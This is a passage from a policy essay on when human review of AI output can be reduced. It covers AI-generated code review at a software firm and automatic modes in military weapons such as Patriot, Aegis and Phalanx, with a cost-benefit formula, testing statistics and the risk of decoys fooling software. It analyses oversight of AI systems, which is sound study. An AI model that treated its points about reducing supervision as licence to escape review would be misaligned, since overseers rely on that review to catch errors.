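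This estimate is rough because OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out tasks with uncertain results. OpenAI also doesn't say in the post how much help an intervention involved, so a one-line clarification may count the same as an hour of debugging. Still, a firm that judged its agents only by how many tasks they finished would overestimate what they could do alone.

Most companies use agents much less. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey. Among organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, compared with 27% in 2025. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

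Although 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Time spent checking AI output might explain some of the difference, but the survey didn't test this. Some respondents also said they felt overwhelmed by the amount of output.

The organisations reporting the largest gains were more likely than the rest to have decided how and when a person must check a model's output. Only 92 respondents were in this group, and they differed from the others in many other ways, including how much they spent on AI. The result is weak evidence that good review rules raise profits, but it counts against the idea that the most successful users of AI just remove people.

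### When review can't keep up

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told his staff to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's software that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

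By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The total grew 3.1-fold, partly because there were more developers, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

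The percentages hide how much the workload grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that nobody reviewed had grown ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving about twice as many without comment. Reviewers would probably have found more to comment on if they had examined the additional work as closely as the old, although a simple change may need no discussion.

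He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers were good enough, or human review hadn't been preventing many serious errors. The damage may also take longer to appear. The study couldn't measure security flaws, service failures or whether the code had become harder to maintain.

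The company was also an unusually favourable case, with many new code repositories and no limit on spending for AI tools. Its experience shows how a firm can drift into reviewing a smaller share of AI's work, but not that other firms can do so safely. The official measure of success counted the extra changes but did not record who had checked them.

### Work that firms have handed over

Automation has gone well where mistakes show up quickly. When OpenAI's researchers had problems with their computing systems, they used to go to help sessions run by other teams. Agents have become good at this troubleshooting, and in 2026 one team stopped holding its sessions. A researcher can usually run the experiment again to see whether the advice worked.

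IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* cites a McKinsey survey in which respondents most often reported scaling up agents in IT (12%), followed by knowledge management (11%) and software engineering (10%), and least often in manufacturing (3%). The difference may partly reflect risk, since a bad instruction to a machine can injure someone and a bad answer about a password does little harm. Cost and older equipment may also explain it.

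Manufacturing was nevertheless among the functions where firms using AI most often reported lower costs, along with supply chains and customer service. Much of that saving must come from AI other than agents, such as software that forecasts demand or inspects parts. Those programs are easier to test because each does one narrow job.

### Business and war compared

A business that automates refunds learns from its mistakes because customers complain, accounts fail to balance and auditors can check a sample. Targeting staff rarely get such feedback. Some businesses also lack it. For example, a firm that rejects a job applicant seldom finds out that the person would have been excellent.

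Business and military uses differ more clearly in whether mistakes can be reversed. The shop can apologise and pay, Lemkin could restore his database, and Deloitte could correct its report. Even an unfairly dismissed employee can get their job back or receive compensation, though neither undoes all the harm. A strike on the wrong building can't be undone at all, so the check has to happen beforehand.

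Firms also pay for many of their errors. Air Canada owed only C$812, and most customers wouldn't have sued over that, but the ruling gave every company with a chatbot a reason to check its chatbot's answers. Civilians harmed by an American strike abroad have little chance of compensation through US courts, which generally reject claims arising from combat. Military discipline and public inquiries could have the same kind of effect as the Air Canada ruling if someone used them and published the results, but that hadn't happened after Minab by early November.

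Fraudsters test businesses' refund limits, and hackers try to trick their agents into giving up data. But a shop can close an account, cap its losses or stop paying refunds for a day while it investigates. An enemy army has far more resources than these attackers, and a headquarters under attack can't easily pause its work to investigate.

That last difference can also favour automation. A shop loses little by making a customer wait until Monday, but a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile and could die waiting for approval. The strongest military case for letting software act alone is therefore missile defence, though the Patriot shootdowns show that even there a wrong identification can kill friendly pilots.

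Ordering ammunition is much more like a business decision, since a later delivery can correct most wrong orders. An army could reasonably give the ordering software spending limits like the refund agent's, with a person approving unusually large orders.

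## When supervision could safely be reduced

Some weapons already fire without anyone approving each shot. Most of them defend ships and bases against missiles, which can arrive before a person has time to decide. Armed forces could also remove case-by-case approval from other tasks, but they would need evidence that human review causes more harm than it prevents.

### The case for less supervision

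People make many of the mistakes that supervision should prevent. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused to misidentified targets. Human operators made most of those misidentifications. Work, who launched Project Maven as deputy defense secretary, expects AI to reduce such errors in some fields, including air defence. But the analysis doesn't show how software would have handled the same cases. In the last public figures for Maven, analysts were more accurate than the software.

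Supervision can also take more people than an armed force has. The CBU-105, an American bomb, releases 40 small warheads, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle within seconds. Approving every attack would take 40 operators, according to Work, who argues that a rule requiring constant supervision could push commanders towards less precise unguided weapons. An officer still chooses the group of vehicles before dropping the bomb, so a person can make the main decision without watching each warhead.

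An opponent may not wait for a human decision either. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Task & Purpose that adversaries are developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically. Jamming adds to the pressure for autonomy, because a remotely piloted drone is useless once it loses its link to the pilot. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, no one has yet fielded a drone that can do the whole job alone, though Russia's V2U comes closest. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply such systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

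The need for full autonomy depends on the war. Harvard's Belfer Center thinks that better defences against drones make it more urgent. But the Center considers a blockade of Taiwan China's most likely strategy, and expects American leaders to avoid fully autonomous weapons there because of the risk of escalation. A blockade could last for months, which leaves time for a person to look at a ship before anyone fires on it.

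### Automatic air and missile defences

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, can search for a missile, track it, fire at it and check whether it has destroyed it without help, according to the U.S. Navy. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) describes such guns as a last line of defence when a threat is seconds from impact. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, which leaves the crew too little time to usefully discuss whether to fire.

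The Navy's Aegis system has an automatic mode for raids that would overwhelm its operators. The operators can quickly take back control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

The Army's Patriot also has an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator halts it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), engineers adapted this mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded skies, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the system, found its rules too "brittle" for ambiguous cases. In its 1984 guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

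The Army switched to an automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for ballistic missiles, but that its apparent success made the Army complacent. The Army cut training and relied on the automatic mode, which had never suited ordinary aircraft, and the shootdowns of 2003 followed.

Users accept these modes when the task is narrow, the threat is familiar, and the weapon operates in a limited area for a short time. CAPTOR, an American mine anchored in deep water from 1979, listened for hostile submarines and ignored surface ships, so it was very unlikely to hit civilians. LOCAAS, a small American flying weapon, could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared it would attack the wrong things, especially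 over larger areas or longer flights. A data link would have let a person confirm each target, but it would have added cost and a new weakness for an enemy to attack.

American policy reflects the same conditions. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, but not to select people as targets. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the 2023 version also exempts supervised systems from senior review if they protect deployed drones and fire only at equipment. The case for speed is weaker for drones, because waiting for approval does not endanger a crew on board.

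### When review pays

A simple test compares what review saves with what it costs. Review pays when

$$e\,d\,L>(1-e)\,f\,M+c$$

Here $e$ is the machine's error rate, $d$ is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and $L$ is the loss from a wrong action. The share of correct advice that the reviewer rejects is $f$, the loss from each rejection is $M$, and the loss from the review itself and the delay is $c$.

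Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Acting on a wrong recommendation counts as a loss of 100 units, rejecting a correct one as 5, and each review as 0.5. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors stops 15 wrong actions and prevents a loss of 1,500 units. If the reviewer also rejects 10% of the 950 correct recommendations, those rejections add a loss of 475 units, and the reviews themselves add 500. Review is worthwhile in this case because it prevents more loss than the 975 units it adds. If the reviewer caught only 10% of the errors, review would prevent a loss of 500 units and still add 975, so it would not be worthwhile.

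The table gives the result per recommendation, with $f$, $M$ and $c$ unchanged.

| Error rate | Errors caught | Loss from a wrong action | Saved by review | Cost of review | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 100 | 1.5 | 0.975 | Yes |
| 5% | 10% | 100 | 0.5 | 0.975 | No |
| 1% | 30% | 100 | 0.3 | 0.995 | No |
| 5% | 10% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.975 | Yes |

If a wrong action would do enough harm, even a poor reviewer is worth having. This is a strong reason to keep reviewing strikes on buildings, because a mistake may destroy a school, while an hour's delay often does little harm.

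Missile defence can give the opposite result. Suppose waiting for approval adds a 20% chance of losing a ship when an alarm is real, and that losing the ship counts as 1,000 units of harm, the same as shooting down a friendly aircraft. If 95% of alarms are real, the delay adds an average of 190 units of harm per alarm. A reviewer who caught every false alarm would prevent an average of only 50. Letting the system fire without approval would then be safer.

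The numbers in most other military cases are unknown. In experiments, people caught between about 20% of errors, among inexperienced readers of mammograms, and over 90%, among West Point cadets identifying aircraft. No armed force has published the share of errors its targeting staff catch. That share also tends to fall as software improves. If the error rate fell from 5% to 0.5% and the reviewer's catch rate fell from 30% to 10%, the saving from review would shrink from 1.5 units to 0.05.

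If a reviewer fails the test, improving the review may be better than removing the reviewer. In the example, suppose a fresh photograph raised the catch rate from 10% to 30% and added 0.3 units to the cost of each review. Review would then save 1.5 units and cost 1.275.

### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is accountability. A person who approves a strike can later explain the decision and answer for it, which is valuable even when the reviewer catches nothing. Work's proposal would keep that responsibility with the commander who activates the weapon and require the commander to know how it is likely to perform. Naming someone responsible afterwards is not enough. The Army's inquiry into the loss of the Navy F/A-18 in 2003 recommended a reprimand for an officer who had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the crew had followed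 their training.

The formula also requires someone to choose $L$. In the example, one wrong action counts as much as 20 wrongly rejected recommendations. An army that valued foreign civilians less could make review look wasteful without changing the software, and the people who would bear the loss have no say in the choice of $L$.

The formula also fails to account for repeated mistakes. If software misidentifies one kind of friendly aircraft, it will probably do so again, and a person who notices the first mistake can prevent later ones. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that Patriot crews limited the damage this way in 2003, and that a Patriot system that nobody could halt might have destroyed many more aircraft.

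People can also catch errors that no tester imagined. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike was unlikely to involve only five, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov used knowledge that was not built into the system. But his case is famous because he was right, and people can also overrule a machine that is correct, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

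### How many tests are enough

To remove the reviewer, an armed force would have to show that the software rarely fails. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A claim of fewer than one failure in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and a claim of fewer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single failure among the 30,000 would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the testers would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to one in 10,000.

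Weapons testers usually have few live trials. FlightGlobal's *US Navy aviation programmes face persistent challenges* reports that a new anti-radar missile had three tests against simulated air defences in fiscal 2025, of which one succeeded. The missile isn't an AI system, but even if all three tests had succeeded, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would have been 63%.

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of tests. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, said in 2017 that the Navy needed both an accredited simulation and a special test ship to judge how well a new version of Aegis could defend a ship against a raid. Live trials alone would not be enough. A simulation can run 30,000 raids overnight, but it will miss any problem its programmers left out. The Air Force's planning experiments, for example, largely left out the weather.

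Whether one failure in 10,000 is good enough depends on how often the software makes decisions. At that rate, a campaign of 13,000 strikes would include about one failure, which would be an excellent record. But CNAS recounts a Defense Science Board estimate that Patriot units in Iraq could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and the same rate would produce 100 misidentifications in every million observations. To rule out an error rate above one per million, testers would need three million trials without an error.

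### Why a clean record may not last

The calculation holds only if the trials resemble the war, and an enemy will try to make the war different. Suppose software passes 30,000 trials, and the enemy then invents a decoy that fools it half the time and uses the decoy in one attack in ten. The failure rate becomes 5%, which is 500 times the 0.01% bound. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the Pentagon's directive lists jamming, false signals and decoys among the possible causes of failure.

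The trials also have to be independent. If testers make 100 small variations on each of 300 scenarios, they have 30,000 trials. But if the software passes or fails all the variations of a scenario together, the testers have only 300 independent results, and the upper bound is 1%.

Backup systems can fail together when they share a weakness. In 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Similarly, two AI models trained on similar images could both miss the same camouflaged launcher.

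Replacing the model weakens the evidence further, because the old trials tested different software. Kane and Chaudhry argue that changing models have made "test now, deploy forever" obsolete. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, so finishing 30,000 trials in that time would mean running 1,000 a day. That is possible with archived images but not with live weapons. A Pentagon board can also waive testing requirements that aren't set by law. Testers could rerun their old cases on each new model, but they would also need cases its developers had never seen, because a model can do well on familiar cases without being reliable on new ones.

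### Partial delegation

An armed force could begin by running the software alongside its staff, without letting it act, and comparing its decisions with theirs. At the Iran campaign's rate of about 340 targets struck a day, 30,000 comparisons would take roughly three months. Investigators would still have to find out what each target really was, because the comparison alone would only show how often the software and the staff agreed.

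Another option is to let the software act alone only when it is confident. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations with 50 errors, but only three of the errors are among the 600 it is most confident about, and a reviewer catches 30% of errors. By the formula, review gains 0.15 units on each of the 600 and loses about 1. On each of the other 400, it gains about 3.5 and loses 0.94. The reviewer should therefore concentrate on the 400. This works only if the software's confidence separates good answers from bad ones. Recent AI agents do this unevenly, and a good decoy could cause a confident mistake.

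Limits on scope protect against mistakes that the software doesn't recognise. A commander can restrict the kinds of target, the area and the time, as with CAPTOR, and can also cap the number of shots. Regulators introduced similar limits on stock exchanges, in the form of automatic halts for sudden falls, after automated trading helped cut the Dow Jones index by nearly 10% within minutes in May 2010. CNAS observes that war has no outside regulator to stop the fighting, so armed forces must build the halts themselves. They would also have to prevent an enemy from using up a ten-shot limit with ten cheap decoys before sending the real missile.

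It makes sense to delegate reversible actions before irreversible ones. Militaries could let software point a camera at a suspicious truck or warn a crew long before they let it fire. The directive already exempts some non-lethal electronic attacks on equipment from senior review. An operator can usually switch off a jammer, but it may already have blocked an ambulance's radio.

Some weapons can be redirected after launch. In April 1999 an American F-15E crew over Serbia guided a missile towards what they had been told was a radar. Twelve seconds from impact the picture became clearer and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, they steered the missile into an empty field. The video later showed a church and no identifiable radar. The crew needed a camera, control of the missile and enough time to avoid the church, and they had just enough time.

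Reducing supervision to monitoring with a stop button leaves the supervisor with a difficult job. An Army general described the Patriot operator's job to Hawley's laboratory as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. The controls can also be confusing. Before the F/A-18 was shot down, the officer in charge had ordered launchers to "ready", apparently intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the order made them fire.

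C-RAM, a land version of Phalanx that protects bases from rockets and mortars, gives the person a more definite job. The software tracks friendly aircraft and prevents the gun from firing near them. Before each engagement, a person confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft are in the way. Both the software and the person check for aircraft, so one may catch what the other misses.

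### How the Pentagon tests its systems

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic operational tests for weapons, but not for advisory software such as Maven. An update to the directive was pending in July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

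The Air Force has kept a human on the loop when flying AI pilots in modified F-16s, according to Defense Daily's *USAF F-16 VENOM Aircraft To Enter DARPA’s Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements Program*. The Pentagon's September 2026 software rules require a person to approve AI-written changes to safety-critical code and developers to record which models they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That record would help testers work out which earlier results still apply.

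But the office that independently checks whether weapons work has shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and by September the number had recovered only to 45. The office's list of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or completed tests. Staff also told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which matters for any weapon that an enemy might jam. The GAO warned of undetected faults but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with one.

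Hegseth has defended accepting more risk in buying weapons "in order to decrease operational risk". People can die because a weapon arrives late. But his argument is stronger for a system whose output a person reviews, because the reviewer may catch some of the faults that testers missed. If the military cut both the tests and the review, those faults would appear in combat.

A second GAO report, in October 2026, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring them after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, no one should remove a system's reviewer without knowing who will notice if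 the system gets worse.

The Pentagon has stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports (Terrill, August 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*), so outsiders will find it harder to judge whether supervision can safely be reduced. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes certifying systems before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where each is likely to fail. Testing would then happen while the Pentagon can still decline to buy, but each major update would need a new certificate.

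### Whether accuracy would be enough

If software passed all these tests and made fewer mistakes than people, some work supports letting it complete an attack that a person had deliberately started, within limits on the target, place and time. On this view, refusing a more accurate weapon means accepting avoidable deaths to preserve a human role.

Others would not let software choose human targets, however accurate it was. CNAS separates the jobs a person does, which helps explain why. As an operator, a person makes the weapon work, and a better machine can take over that job. As a fail-safe, a person stops a weapon that has gone wrong, and good tests might make that less necessary. But a person also judges whether an attack is worth the harm it would do, and a lower error rate doesn't make software answerable for that judgement.

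Supporters of delegation can reply that shells and land mines make no moral judgements either, but a person chooses where and when to fire a shell. A mine is closer to an autonomous weapon, and many countries have banned mines that target people. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lawyer and officer, told Task & Purpose that a mine can't distinguish friend from foe and is hard to recall.

There is also a practical objection to relying on accuracy. If software halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, but an armed force then carried out three times as many strikes, wrong strikes would rise by 50%. Governments, rather than software, decide how many strikes to make, but cheaper and faster strikes make it easier to choose more of them.

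The two sides are closer than they seem. Few people object when a ship's gun automatically fires at a missile, which has nobody inside, and even Work reserves the decision to begin a lethal attack for people. They disagree mostly about how specific that decision must be. An officer can approve an attack on one radar, on every tank in a valley with no civilians for two hours, or on every suspected fighter in a city for a month. Each is a human decision, but in the last case the officer knows almost nothing about the people the software will select as targets.
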